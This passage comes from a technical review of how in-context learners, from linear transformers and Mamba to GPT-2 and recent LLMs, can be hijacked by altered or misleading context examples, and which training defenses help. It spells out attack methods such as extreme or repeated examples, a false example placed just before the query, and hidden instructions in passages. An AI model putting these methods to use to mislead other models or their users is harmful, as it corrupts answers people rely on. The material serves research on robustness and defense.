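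Fu and Wang try to explain this in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They add an embedding matrix W_E to the one-layer linear transformer, so that the layer receives W_E x in place of each input x. During training, the attacker moves the embedding of every example by up to ε. During testing, it moves the original inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ. (N now counts all the examples, including those M.)

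They again train on a surrogate loss and find that the model predicts as if its weight matrix were

W_Eᵀ (W_E ΓΛ W_Eᵀ + tr(Λ) ε² I)⁻¹ W_E Λ

This has the same form as the suffix result. The attacker's share of the context is now one, so tr(Λ) replaces ψ.

The effect of W_E is easiest to see through its singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches different directions. With Λ = I, 20 dimensions and 40 examples, a direction with singular value s gets the weight

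s² / (1.525s² + 20ε²)

Without adversarial training, this is 0.66 for every s above zero. With ε² = 0.05, it is 0.10 for s = 1/3, 0.40 for s = 1 and 0.61 for s = 3. Moving an embedding by ε is the same as moving the input by ε/s, so training covers only tiny input changes in a strongly stretched direction (large s) and barely alters the weight. It covers large changes when the direction is strongly compressed (small s), and the model almost stops using that direction.

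Fu and Wang prove that if the embedding has no more dimensions than the input, the loss under the test attack is at most of order

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σ sᵢ⁴ / (s_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. Here sᵢ are the singular values and s_min is the smallest. For a fixed embedding matrix, the fraction falls as ε grows, and they take this to explain why altering embeddings in training protects against altered inputs. The explanation is sound for this model, but it is shrinkage again. As ε grows, every weight goes to zero, and so does every answer.

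The bound is also smaller when the singular values of the embedding matrix are neither too large nor too small. Fu and Wang therefore propose adding a penalty proportional to the variance of these values to continuous adversarial training. They tested it on language models.

But the variance measures only how much the singular values differ, and their overall size also matters. If an embedding matrix's singular values are all 100 and ε² = 0.05, the variance is zero but the matrix has almost no protection.

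Training the linear model even pushes W_E toward such a matrix. If W_E doubles and the attention weights shrink to a quarter, every clean prediction stays the same, because the embedding enters the prediction twice. But a perturbation of size ε in the embedding now moves the prediction only half as far. A larger embedding therefore always reduces the training loss, and in the limit neither the training attack nor the defense has any effect. The weights that Fu and Wang derive are optimal for a given W_E, but the loss has no minimum at any finite W_E. In practice, something else has to keep the embeddings from growing, such as holding the embedding matrix fixed or nearly fixed.

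### Why more linear layers do not help to single out an example

A linear transformer can't make a first fit and then discount the examples that disagree with it, however many layers it has.

This is because each linear attention layer multiplies every column of the prompt matrix by the same matrix, which depends on the examples only through three sums: Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, Σ yᵢxᵢ and Σ yᵢ². The sums for the new columns depend only on the old sums, so later layers and the final prediction also depend on the examples only through the original three sums. Two contexts of the same length with the same three sums therefore always produce the same prediction.

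Multiplying an example's input and label by 10 multiplies its contribution to all three sums by 100. One such example therefore has the same effect on a linear transformer of any depth as a hundred copies of the original, if the two contexts have the same length (for instance, because the shorter one is padded with blank examples). A robust method would treat the hundred copies as much stronger evidence than the one extreme example, or at least treat the two cases differently.

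The layers can shrink a direction along which Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ is unusually large, as it is along an enormous input. But in the feature attack on the one-layer model, the altered input points along the query. If its length is 15.2, as in the earlier example with 40 inputs, the average squared component along the query is about 6.7 instead of about 1. A layer that shrank directions of that size to zero would remove the attack, but it would also remove all the information the clean examples provide about the answer, so the prediction would again be close to zero.

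This argument doesn't appear in the papers on hijacking, but it follows from the definition of linear attention. It applies to layers without positional encoding in which every column uses the same set of examples. It also explains why these models can run gradient descent or approximate least squares, which need only the sums, but not hard thresholding, which needs the error on each example separately.

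### What softmax, gates and feed-forward layers add

A standard transformer has two components that treat examples individually. Softmax attention gives each example its own weight, which is not a polynomial in the example's entries. Feed-forward layers process each column separately and can approximate a cutoff.

In principle, these are enough to implement a version of Bhatia and colleagues' hard-thresholding algorithm. Early layers could compute a provisional fit and write each example's error into its column. A feed-forward layer could then mark the examples with large errors, and later attention layers could leave them out of a second fit. Such a model would lose little accuracy on clean prompts, because no example in them has a large error once the fit is good.

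Softmax alone doesn't provide this. A softmax attention layer outputs a weighted average of vectors, one per column. *ProTransformer* (2024) points out that this average also solves the weighted least-squares problem of minimizing Σ aⱼ‖vⱼ − z‖² over z, where aⱼ are the attention weights and vⱼ the vectors. Squaring the distances lets distant vectors strongly affect the average. If 40 vectors have equal weight and one moves by 400, the average moves by 10.

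*ProTransformer* proposes replacing the squared distance with a penalty that grows more slowly, such as the Huber loss. Another option, the minimax concave penalty, stops growing beyond a threshold, so a sufficiently distant vector has no influence. This approach redesigns the attention layer, while adversarial training would have to get a similar effect from ordinary layers.

*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can produce a selective defense, though for a one-layer version of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. The layer consists of linear attention followed by a gate, which multiplies each example's contribution by a number between 0 and 1. The gate computes this number from the example and the ones after it.

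In the classification task, some training examples contain an extra pattern that makes their labels unreliable. In the paper's example, movie reviews containing "boring" are labeled negative, except when they mention James Bond. When the model is trained on such prompts, the gate learns to close for examples with the extra pattern, while attention selects examples that share the query's relevant pattern. The gate also gives less weight to examples further from the query.

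Li, Lu and colleagues also train the same layer without the gate, which makes it a linear transformer. It learns faster and needs smaller batches than the gated model, but it generalizes well only if fewer than half of the test examples are corrupted. The gated model can tolerate a corrupted share close to one. Both results assume that the corrupted examples are limited in size, which is why the linear transformer can withstand many of them here, even though a single example of unlimited size can hijack it in regression.

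The guarantee for the gated model has two conditions. First, the corrupting patterns in the test prompt may be new, but they must be positive combinations of patterns from training. Second, the test prompt must contain fewer corrupted examples than a typical training prompt did. If a share p of the examples in training prompts of length l_train is corrupted, the corrupted share in a test prompt of length l_test must be below p · l_train/l_test. Anwar and colleagues' models trained with three altered examples resisted seven, which is more than the second condition would allow.

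The gate also identifies corrupted examples by a visible feature and does not compare them with the other examples. If a hijacker changes only a label and keeps it within the normal range, the example lacks that feature, and detecting the change requires comparing the example with the rest of the context.

Anwar and colleagues' adversarially trained models might compare examples with each other, or they might have learned what alterations found by gradient search tend to look like. The moderate loss of accuracy after label-attack training would fit the second possibility, because an altered label is a single number and is hard to recognize unless it is extreme. But a model that compared examples imperfectly could also lose accuracy.

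An attack limited to inputs and labels of ordinary size would help to show how an adversarially trained GPT-2-style model resists hijacking. Four examples of ordinary size are enough to hijack the linear transformer. If the GPT-2-style model resisted both limited and unlimited attacks, it would probably be comparing the examples with each other. If it resisted only unlimited attacks, checking the size of the inputs and labels would protect it about as well without adversarial training.

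## Whether more varied or contaminated training tasks protect

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because it searches for new attacks at every step. Better ordinary training data might protect a model with less compute. The data could include more tasks, cover a wider range of tasks, or contain some contaminated examples from the start. Papers use "task diversity" for both the number of tasks and their spread, but these can differ, since a million nearly identical weight vectors count as many tasks with little spread.

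### Recalling known tasks or solving new ones

In the standard setup, every training prompt has a new weight vector. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead drew a fixed set of T vectors before training and built every prompt from one of them. They trained GPT-2-style models on eight-dimensional problems with up to 16 examples and label noise of variance σ² = 0.25.

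If the T vectors are the only possible tasks, there is a better method than regression. The model can check how well each stored vector fits the examples and average the vectors accordingly:

ŵ = Σ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of the stored vector w⁽ⁱ⁾ on the examples, and the weights pᵢ add up to one. A vector whose Eᵢ is 5 higher than another's gets about 1/22,000 of the other's weight. After a few examples, the average is usually almost identical to one stored vector, so the method amounts to recalling a known task.

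With up to about 64 training tasks, the models were nearly optimal on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved toward those of ridge regression, which works for any weight vector.

Raventós and colleagues located the turning point, between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, by giving the models more prompts per task. Below this threshold, the extra training brought the models closer to recall. Above it, they moved closer to ridge regression, even though recall would have given a lower training loss. The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled. It was lower for smaller models and for models trained with a stronger penalty on large weights.

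Later work, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), reports the same shift for several kinds of problem, including one about drawing balls from urns. For linear attention, *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an earlier proof that the shift happens when there are as many tasks as dimensions. It adds that the threshold stays there when the training tasks have more structure, and that it doesn't depend on the test tasks. A linear layer needs far fewer tasks to generalize because it can't store individual vectors and can only learn which directions they cover.

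### What recall and regression allow an attacker

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of training tasks and then tested hijacking on the resulting models. However, the formulas for recall and ridge regression show what an attacker could do to a model that followed them exactly.

A model that recalls tasks always outputs a weighted average of the T answers w⁽ⁱ⁾·x_query, so no context can push the output outside their range. For a typical query in eight dimensions, 64 stored vectors give answers between about −6.7 and 6.7, and 16,384 vectors give answers between about −11 and 11, so an attacker could not make the model output 100 in either case.

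Within that range, an attacker can easily hijack the model by picking a wrong stored vector w′, making one input long and giving it exactly the label that w′ predicts. Suppose the other 15 examples are clean. Two stored vectors are typically a distance of 4 apart, so each clean example adds about 16 to the squared error of w′, or 240 in total. The altered example outweighs this if the true w mispredicts its label by more than √240 ≈ 15.5. An input pointing along w′ − w needs a length of only 3.9 for this, which is 1.4 times the normal length. A longer input also rules out the remaining stored vectors, and the model then answers every query as though the task were w′. Because the output varies continuously with the altered example, the attacker can also make the model output any value between the smallest and largest answers that the stored vectors give.

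Recall protects better when the attacker's examples have correct labels. If the labels contain no noise, the true vector fits all of them perfectly, so no other stored vector can get a larger weight. An attacker can use uninformative examples to keep the model from identifying the true task, but can't make it give a wrong task more weight.

Ridge regression lacks this protection because it assumes a weight near zero in every direction that the examples don't cover. If the context contains only copies of one long, correctly labeled input in the direction of a unit vector u, the prediction is close to (w·u)(u·x_query). By choosing u, the attacker can move it anywhere between

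(w·x_query − ‖w‖‖x_query‖)/2 and (w·x_query + ‖w‖‖x_query‖)/2

In eight dimensions, when the correct answer is 2.8, this range typically runs from −2.6 to 5.4.

An attacker can use false labels to shift the predictions of ridge regression without limit, just as with least squares. Training on more tasks therefore removes the cap on the model's output, but it also lets the model solve tasks it has never seen.

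Training on many tasks doesn't by itself protect a model, since the models that Anwar and colleagues hijacked were trained on a new task in every prompt. Theorem 4.1 also assumes an unlimited supply of tasks.

The effect of training on few tasks is less certain. Raventós and colleagues compared their models with the formulas only on clean prompts, and a GPT-2-style model can match least squares on clean prompts but differ from it under attack. A one-layer linear transformer can't gain the cap, since it can't compute the exponential weights. If its training set contains each vector together with its negative, the usual prediction formula still applies and only W changes. One altered example can then force any output, even after training on two tasks.

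*When Context Sticks* (2026) reports the closest experiment, finding that the training schedule affects how well models handle conflicting examples. The schedules present several kinds of task one kind at a time, in random order, or with harder kinds gradually added to the earlier ones. They vary the order and mixture of tasks but don't isolate the effect of their number.

### Test tasks unlike the training tasks

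*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) examines the number of training tasks separately from their spread, using 480 models. Each model trained on between four and 2,048 tasks, whose weight vectors covered a range of directions between 15° and 180° wide. Models trained on many tasks within a narrow range did well inside that range and poorly outside it. In higher dimensions, models needed more tasks but not a wider range of directions.

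*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity through low-dimensional subspaces of tasks and proves that models can generalize to regions of the task space that have zero probability in training. But wider training can have a drawback. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a proof by Azizian and Hasan that the choice of training tasks involves a trade-off between robustness to new tasks and the number of examples the model needs.

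*Bigger Is Safer* considers the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the distribution of test tasks. The adversary may use any distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the expected one, which means moving the weight vectors by at most ρ in root mean square. For a one-layer linear transformer with N context examples, the paper bounds the loss by

normal loss + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

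The capacity term m is the dimension of each attention head, not the total number of parameters. This dimension limits how many directions of the input the head can compare. The bound implies that the tolerable shift grows like √m.

The proof assumes Gaussian tasks and treats the trained layer as performing exact ridge regression. A single linear layer can't do that, because it takes only one preconditioned gradient step.

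The role of m is also an assumption. The paper's lemma about how strongly predictions respond to a change of task has a constant that doesn't contain m. The factor √(d/m) enters later, through a "scaling assumption" about multi-head attention. The accompanying Lean proofs check the derivation from stated axioms but can't show that real attention heads scale this way.

A model's weakness should be judged by how its error changes, not by how strongly it responds to the task. A perfect model has to follow every change in w, and a model that always answers zero doesn't respond to the task at all.

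The one-layer model trained and tested on 40 examples in 20 dimensions has a mean squared error of 0.344‖w‖², whatever the direction of w, so its worst case can be calculated directly. The adversary does the most damage by multiplying every weight vector by the same factor, which raises the average of ‖w‖² from 20 to (√20 + ρ)². At ρ = 1, the error rises from 6.9 to 10.3. The head dimension affects this result only if the heads together have fewer than d dimensions and so can't represent W.

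*Bigger Is Safer* also describes a simulation that varies the spread of the training tasks. Models trained on a narrow spread failed on new tasks even without an adversary, while models trained on a wide spread tolerated larger shifts. Ridge regression explains this, because its penalty is the noise variance divided by the variance of the training tasks. With 40 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, a model trained on tasks of variance 1 shrinks its estimate of w by about 0.6%. Training on tasks of variance 0.01 raises this to about 38%, which is far too much for test tasks of ordinary size.

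None of these results cover hijacking. When the task shifts, a new w produces every label in the prompt, so the examples still agree with each other, whereas a hijacker's altered example usually contradicts the rest.

### Training on noisy labels

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained GPT-2-style models on 20-dimensional regression with Gaussian noise in the labels, and compared noise levels with standard deviations from 0 to 1. When the test labels had noise below about 0.5, noisy training made little difference. Above that level, models trained with more noise predicted better. Among the smallest models, which had three layers, those trained with more noise were less accurate on clean prompts.

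This robustness probably wouldn't protect against a hijacker. The best response to more Gaussian noise is a larger ridge penalty, which leaves the prediction linear in the labels. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, shifting the prediction by 5 requires a label change of about 31 under least squares, and only about 34 under the ridge penalty that is optimal for a noise level of 1.

Cheng and colleagues also tested six kinds of noise on models trained with clean labels. Salt-and-pepper noise is the most similar to a label attack, because it changes a random share of the labels by one of two fixed amounts. Under this noise, the models' errors were larger than those from always answering zero. The models tolerated a noise level of only 0.22 without visible harm, compared with 0.45 for Gaussian noise. Cheng and colleagues didn't include salt-and-pepper noise in training, so their results don't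 show whether a model could learn to ignore it.

### Training on prompts with outliers

In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) trained models on prompts in which many examples were useless. In one task, they replaced about 90% of the examples with the same fixed outlier, and in another, they replaced about half with varied outliers built from random vectors perpendicular to the true w. Mamba, the gated alternative to the transformer, did better than the transformer with the fixed outlier but worse with the varied ones.

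Both kinds of model therefore learned to ignore many bad examples. But the outliers were easy to recognize because their labels were vectors with an unusual format, while ordinary labels were single numbers followed by zeros. A hijacker would have no reason to mark the altered examples this way.

Li, Lu and colleagues proved their guarantees for Mamba and the linear transformer in a similar setting, where some examples contain a corrupting pattern. These examples have random labels in training, but an attacker may label them by any rule in testing.

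The limits given earlier, one half for the linear transformer and nearly one for Mamba, are sufficient conditions, so they don't by themselves prove that the linear transformer fails above one half. But if corrupted examples have flipped labels and count as much as clean ones, the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones only when they are in the majority.

Even when the corrupted share α is below one half, the linear transformer needs many examples. The number required grows like α/(0.5 − α)², because a narrow majority is hard to detect in a small sample. Going from α = 0.4 to α = 0.49 raises this number by a factor of about 120. The number Mamba requires grows like 1/(1 − α), which increases by less than a fifth over the same range.

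In experiments with 20 examples per prompt, Li, Lu and colleagues corrupted 60% of the training examples. Mamba's error stayed below 1% until the corrupted share in the test prompts was close to 80%, beyond the 60% that the theorem covers. The linear transformer's error was large once the share exceeded one half.

Mamba's guarantee also requires the corrupting pattern to be at least as strong in testing as it was in training, so an attacker who used a fainter version would be outside it. The gate creates another opening because it favors recent examples. It multiplies the contribution of example i by

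gᵢ (1 − gᵢ₊₁)(1 − gᵢ₊₂) …

where each g is a number between 0 and 1 computed from one column of the prompt, and the product runs up to the query. A corrupted example has a g near zero, so it contributes almost nothing and leaves earlier examples unaffected. If clean examples have a g of about one half, each contributes half as much as the clean example after it. A hijacker could place a false example without the pattern just before the query, where it would count about as much as all the earlier examples together. In the linear transformer, it would be one example among many.

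The position of corrupted reviews also mattered in a test on movie reviews. Li, Lu and colleagues trained three-layer models on prompts in which a quarter of the eight reviews contained the phrase "James Bond", then tested them with the phrase in three quarters. Mamba was 74.1% accurate when the corrupted reviews were farthest from the query and 72.0% accurate when they were closest. The linear transformer stayed near 70% in both cases.

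### When the attacker changes only the query

Two papers by Kumano prove that robustness learned across many training tasks can carry over to new ones. The attacker in these papers makes a small change to the query and leaves the context unchanged.

The earlier paper covers one linear layer. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) uses classification tasks in which one coordinate of the input equals the label and the others are only weakly related to the label. The coordinate that equals the label differs from task to task, so the model has to identify it from the examples. The attacker may change every coordinate of the query by up to ε, which can overwhelm the weakly related coordinates but not the one that equals the label.

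Standard training produces a layer that adds up the query's coordinates. The examples affect the size of the output but not the predicted class. With adversarial training at a moderate ε, the layer weights each coordinate roughly by its typical size in the examples, so strong features count for more.

Suppose the strong feature has size 20, there are k weak features of size 1, and the attacker can change each coordinate by 2. The standard model's average score for the correct class is

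20 + k − 2(1 + k) = 18 − k

so the attack succeeds once there are 18 weak features. For the adversarially trained model, the score is

20² + k − 2(20 + k) = 360 − k

and it takes 360. For a new task with strong features of size α and weak ones of size β, Kumano and colleagues prove that the adversarially trained model tolerates on the order of (α/β)² weak features per strong one. The standard model tolerates only on the order of α/β.

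On real images, adversarial training also raised accuracy under attack, from 4% to 72% on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset but only from 21% to 34% on the more varied CIFAR-10 photographs. Clean accuracy on MNIST fell from 94% to 93%. When the training attack is too strong, the best weights are all zero and the model stops responding to its input. The theorems also concern the average score, which can be positive even if the model often gets the class wrong.

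### The best classifier against a perturbed query

Kumano's paper of October 2026 removes several of these limits by bounding the error rate itself and allowing any number of layers and features of any size. The inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and the two classes have opposite means. All tasks share a mean μ and a covariance Σ, but each applies its own random rotation U to the inputs. The model has to infer this rotation from clean examples.

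The attacker may move the query by a distance of at most ε√d. The classifier with the lowest possible error under this attack takes the sign of a weighted sum of the query's coordinates. Before the rotation by U, its weights are

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where τ is the solution of

τ ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = ε√d

Without an attack τ is zero, and it grows with the distance the attacker can move the query.

For example, let μ = (1, 1) and Σ = diag(0.1, 2). Both coordinates have the same average size, but the first varies much less, so it is more reliable. With τ = 0 the weights are 1/0.1 = 10 and 1/2 = 0.5, a ratio of 20 to 1. With τ = 1 they are 1/1.1 = 0.91 and 1/3 = 0.33, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. This value of τ corresponds to an attacker who can move the query by about 0.97.

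The standard classifier relies almost entirely on the first coordinate. That works well on clean queries, but the attacker can cancel nearly all of that coordinate's average signal. The robust classifier spreads its weight more evenly, so a single change to the query does less damage. The error rates follow from the Gaussian distribution:

| Classifier | Ratio of weights | Error on clean queries | Error under attack |
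|---|---|---|---|
| Weights proportional to μ | 1 : 1 | 8.4% | 33% |
| Best without an attack (τ = 0) | 20 : 1 | 0.06% | 40% |
| Best under this attack (τ = 1) | 2.7 : 1 | 1.2% | 29% |

### Why the model needs several layers

Each layer in Kumano's construction adds to the label row of the prompt matrix and leaves the inputs unchanged. With many examples, one layer can apply weights proportional to μ to the query. A second layer can add a multiple of Σμ to those weights, a third a multiple of Σ²μ, and so on. The robust weights are a combination of the first r of these vectors. Here r is the number of distinct variances in Σ along which μ has a component. A model with L ≥ r layers can therefore represent the robust classifier.

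In the example r is 2, and the robust weights are 0.94μ − 0.30Σμ. If two layers multiply their updates by ξ₁ and ξ₂, the resulting weights are

(ξ₁ + ξ₂)μ + ξ₁ξ₂(Σ + μμᵀ)μ

Setting ξ₁ = 1.72 and ξ₂ = −0.18 gives the robust weights. The same two values work for every rotation, because the model gets the rotation from the examples.

Kumano proves that, with suitable weights, the gap between the model's error and the lowest possible error shrinks like 1/N as the number of examples N grows. The condition L ≥ r is sufficient but not always necessary. In an experiment with r = 10, two layers already came close to the optimum.

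### Standard training falls short even with unlimited tasks

For a model that minimizes the adversarial training loss on T tasks, the excess error is at most of order 1/√T + 1/N. Training on a hundred times as many tasks reduces the first term by a factor of ten but doesn't affect the second. More training tasks therefore improve robustness here, provided the training is adversarial.

Standard training leaves a gap whenever ε > 0 and r ≥ 2, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The model learns the task perfectly, but it learns the best classifier for clean queries, which has different weights from the best classifier for contaminated ones. In the example, the gap is 11 percentage points (40% versus 29%). If r = 1, both classifiers have the same weights up to scale, and standard training is enough.

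The guarantee covers new rotations but not arbitrary new tasks, because μ and Σ stay the same. Robustness also lowers clean accuracy and requires more examples. Standard prediction needs one example to come within a fixed margin of the best possible error, while robust prediction needs a number that grows like √d for the same margin.

Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with softmax on image classes that hadn't appeared in training. On the Caltech-256 dataset, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 24% to 62% and lowered clean accuracy from 78% to 75%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 28% to 53%, but clean accuracy fell from 77% to 67%.

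A model can be optimal against these attacks on the query and still be easy to hijack through its examples. In Kumano's construction, every layer is linear in the example labels, so the final score is too. An attacker who can replace one label with any number can therefore set the score to any value, except in the rare case where that label has no effect. The two-layer model with ξ₁ = 1.72 and ξ₂ = −0.18 is as robust as possible to a perturbed query, but one false label can reverse its answer.

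## Whether the results carry over to large language models

The models in the theory take lists of numbers as input. A language model takes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and it has already encoded many facts during training. No theorem links the two kinds of model, so researchers have to test each result on language models. They have directly tested two predictions: that deeper models are harder to hijack with true examples, and that adversarial training against short attacks protects against longer ones. The evidence on hijacking through a single altered example is indirect.

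### Repeating a true sentence to GPT-2

Li and colleagues tested the depth prediction on the four sizes of GPT-2, which have 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers and are all tiny by present standards. They built four sets of prompts, about people's native languages, their citizenships, the sports they are best at, and the cities landmarks are in. Each set has 300 to 700 items, mostly from CounterFact, an existing dataset of facts. Each item is a true sentence that rules out a wrong answer, followed by an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. The researchers repeated the true sentence until the model gave the wrong answer, and recorded the number of repeats.

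For example, the models complete "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". If the true sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" is repeated enough times before the prompt, they answer "basketball" instead. The switch took two repeats in the 12-layer model, eight in the 24-layer model and 11 in the 36-layer model. Deeper models also took more repeats on average in the four sets of prompts.

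The sentence can be read as a context example if it is split before its last word. The input, "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing", resembles the query, but its correct label, "basketball", differs from the query's label.

The result agrees with the prediction, but it doesn't show that depth is the cause. From the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, the width also grows, from 768 to 1,600 numbers per token, and the parameter count rises from 124 million to 1.5 billion.

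The theory also predicts a much smaller effect of depth than the Nadal example shows, where the 36-layer model withstood more than five times as many repeats as the 12-layer one. Assuming the answer flips once half the memory is gone, the closed form for gradient descent on repeated examples predicts that a model with 36 steps withstands only about 2% more copies than one with 12, if the total movement is the same. With the best step size for each depth, the difference is still just a few percent, and the 12-step model can be the one that withstands more.

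Better memory could explain a larger difference. In the two-dimensional example used earlier, doubling s, the part of the remembered score that copies can't erase, lets a deep model withstand about 2.4 times as many copies. Larger language models seem to remember facts more strongly. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured logits, the scores a model gives tokens before converting them to probabilities. Their fitted curves imply that, without any added context, the correct answer's logit nearly doubles between the smallest model in a family, with 111 million parameters, and the largest, with 13 billion. A fair test of depth would compare models with different depths but equal parameter counts, on facts they know equally well.

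Li and colleagues also excluded from the averages any item that still hadn't flipped when the prompt reached the model's maximum length. Suppose one model's four items flip after 2, 4, 6 and 8 repeats, for an average of 5. If another model flips on one item after three repeats and never on the other three, its average is 3, although it is much more robust. Dropping resistant items often makes robust models look weaker than they are, so the true trend may be steeper than the reported one. The median would avoid this problem whenever more than half of the items flip.

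### Examples or associated words?

Jiang and colleagues explain the same kind of failure without gradient descent. They suggest that language models work like an associative memory, in which words in a prompt call up related words regardless of what the sentences mean. For example, mentioning Chicago makes "Chicago" a more likely answer, even when the prompt includes a statement that the Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago.

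They tested this on the 21,919 items in CounterFact, using GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2-7B. They preceded each prompt with an instruction not to think of a particular wrong answer. The share of items for which the model ranked that answer above the correct one rose significantly, and rose further when they repeated the instruction up to five times. True sentences that denied the wrong answer had a similar effect. Even a word related to the wrong answer, such as "France" for "French", could be enough.

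To study the idea mathematically, they invented a task in which every token has a list of yes-or-no features. With three features there are eight tokens, from 000 to 111. The tokens in a context tend to share most of their features with the correct answer but are never the answer itself. In the simplest version, every context token is a neighbor of the answer, meaning it differs from it in exactly one feature, so a context of 110, 101 and 011 points to 111. If an attacker adds 100, 010 and two copies of 001, the context contains four neighbors of 000 and only three of 111, and a model that picks the token with the most neighbors switches to 000.

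Jiang and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can solve this task. Attention gathers the tokens in the context, and the value matrix, which determines what attention copies, stores which tokens belong together. Word order doesn't matter in the task, so a word like "not" can't reverse the effect of the word after it.

Both accounts predict that more repeats do more damage, so the GPT-2 experiment can't distinguish between them, but an experiment that varied the repeated sentence could. In the gradient-descent account, an example's influence depends on how similar its input is to the query. A sentence about an unrelated person who is bad at basketball should therefore mislead the model less than one about Nadal. A sentence that mentions basketball at the start, where the word doesn't complete a phrase like the query, should also mislead it less. If only the presence of associated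 words matters, the word "basketball" should have about the same effect in each case.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test inside five models, including the 48-layer GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The test looked at attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each read and copy selected parts of the text. Some heads copy a word because the text before it matches the text at the end of the prompt, which is close to learning from an example. When the researchers removed the matching text but kept the word and its position, the same heads still copied the word, but more weakly.

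So each account seems to describe part of what happens. The heads also promoted words related to the ones they copied, more than they would by copying alone. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that related words can mislead a model.

Copying explains why a wrong word gains support, but not why the correct one loses it. In one example from *The Intrusion Pathway*, putting a sentence about computers and simulations before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 2.3. This divides its odds by about 10 relative to a word whose logit stays the same. A false statement that the capital is Munich lowers the logit only slightly more, by 2.6.

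The researchers traced part of this loss to a small set of heads that attend mostly to the question when there is no added text. With irrelevant text in front, these heads attend more to that text and contribute less to the correct answer. This resembles Li and colleagues' closed form, where copies erase the memory while adding the wrong label. But softmax may cause much of the effect in language models, because a head's attention weights must add up to one, so attention to the added text leaves less for the question.

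Stopping about ten of these heads (roughly 1% of a model's heads) from reading the added text restored 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks and preserved most of the benefit of helpful context. A broader intervention, which reset the output of all attention heads in the middle layers, reversed 41–90% of the drop in the correct answer's logit but removed 45–87% of the gain from helpful context.

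### Scale helps against some contexts and hurts against others

*Better and Worse with Scale* has the most systematic measurements of how model size changes the effect of misleading text. The researchers tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, then repeated the tests on the Pythia family. They put a short text containing a wrong answer before each factual question and measured how much that answer's logit rose.

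| Added text | Rise in the wrong answer's logit, 111 million parameters | Rise, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| False statement that contradicts the correct answer | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| True statement on a related subject | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The related true statements are closest to true-example hijacking. For the question about Germany's capital, one might be that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. In the smallest model, these statements raised the wrong answer's logit by 5.7 more than the correct answer's. In the largest model, the difference was about 0.6, partly because the statements also gave more support to the correct answer. Larger models therefore resist this kind of misleading text much better, but the Cerebras-GPT models, like the GPT-2 models, differ in more than depth.

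Random words, unlike false statements, had a larger effect on larger models. In the largest model, a false statement raised the wrong answer's logit only slightly more than a random word did, which suggests that most of the remaining effect of false statements at that size could come from the presence of the wrong word alone. Irrelevant sentences also had a slightly larger effect on larger models.

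All four trends had the same direction in Pythia. However, both model families date from 2023, and neither has been trained further to act as an assistant.

Results for more recent models are also mixed. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on questions accompanied by distracting text. The distracting text generally affected larger models less, but the only large improvement was between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models scored almost the same.

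*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports that larger models are less robust when the distracting text contains instructions. In its benchmark, the user asks a model to perform one task on a passage from an outside source. The passage contains three other instructions in inconspicuous places, which the model should treat as text and not follow.

No single prediction about scale fits all of these results. Larger models are better at rejecting claims that contradict facts they have learned. But better factual knowledge gives little protection against random words, which contain no claim, or embedded instructions, which can be reasonable in themselves.

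### Small average effects can hide large individual ones

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on questions from four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times with no added text and 20 times with about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before the question. The repeated attempts let them estimate how often the model got each question right in each condition.

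GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark, but much of the effect canceled out because some questions became harder and others easier. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 10 points for GPT-5.5, 26 for GPT-5.4 and 47 for Mistral-Large-3. These figures are corrected for random variation between attempts.

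The affected questions differed from model to model, and the changes had an average correlation of zero between models. This resembles the hijacking attacks that worked on one deep GPT-2-style regression model but not on another. In both cases, testing one model would reveal little about another's weak points.

Answers tended to change more on questions where the model was already uncertain, though the correlation was only 0.21 after correcting for shared noise. Similarly, in the classification theory, predictions are easiest to flip for queries close to the decision boundary. But uncertainty didn't predict whether the added text would help or hurt, whereas the attacker in the theory knows which way to shift the prediction.

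Nobody in this experiment chose the text to cause a particular error, so the results are better evidence about accidental disruption than about hijacking. An attacker who tailored the text to a question could presumably do more damage. The made-up words also didn't contain the wrong answers, so copying from the context can't fully explain the effect.

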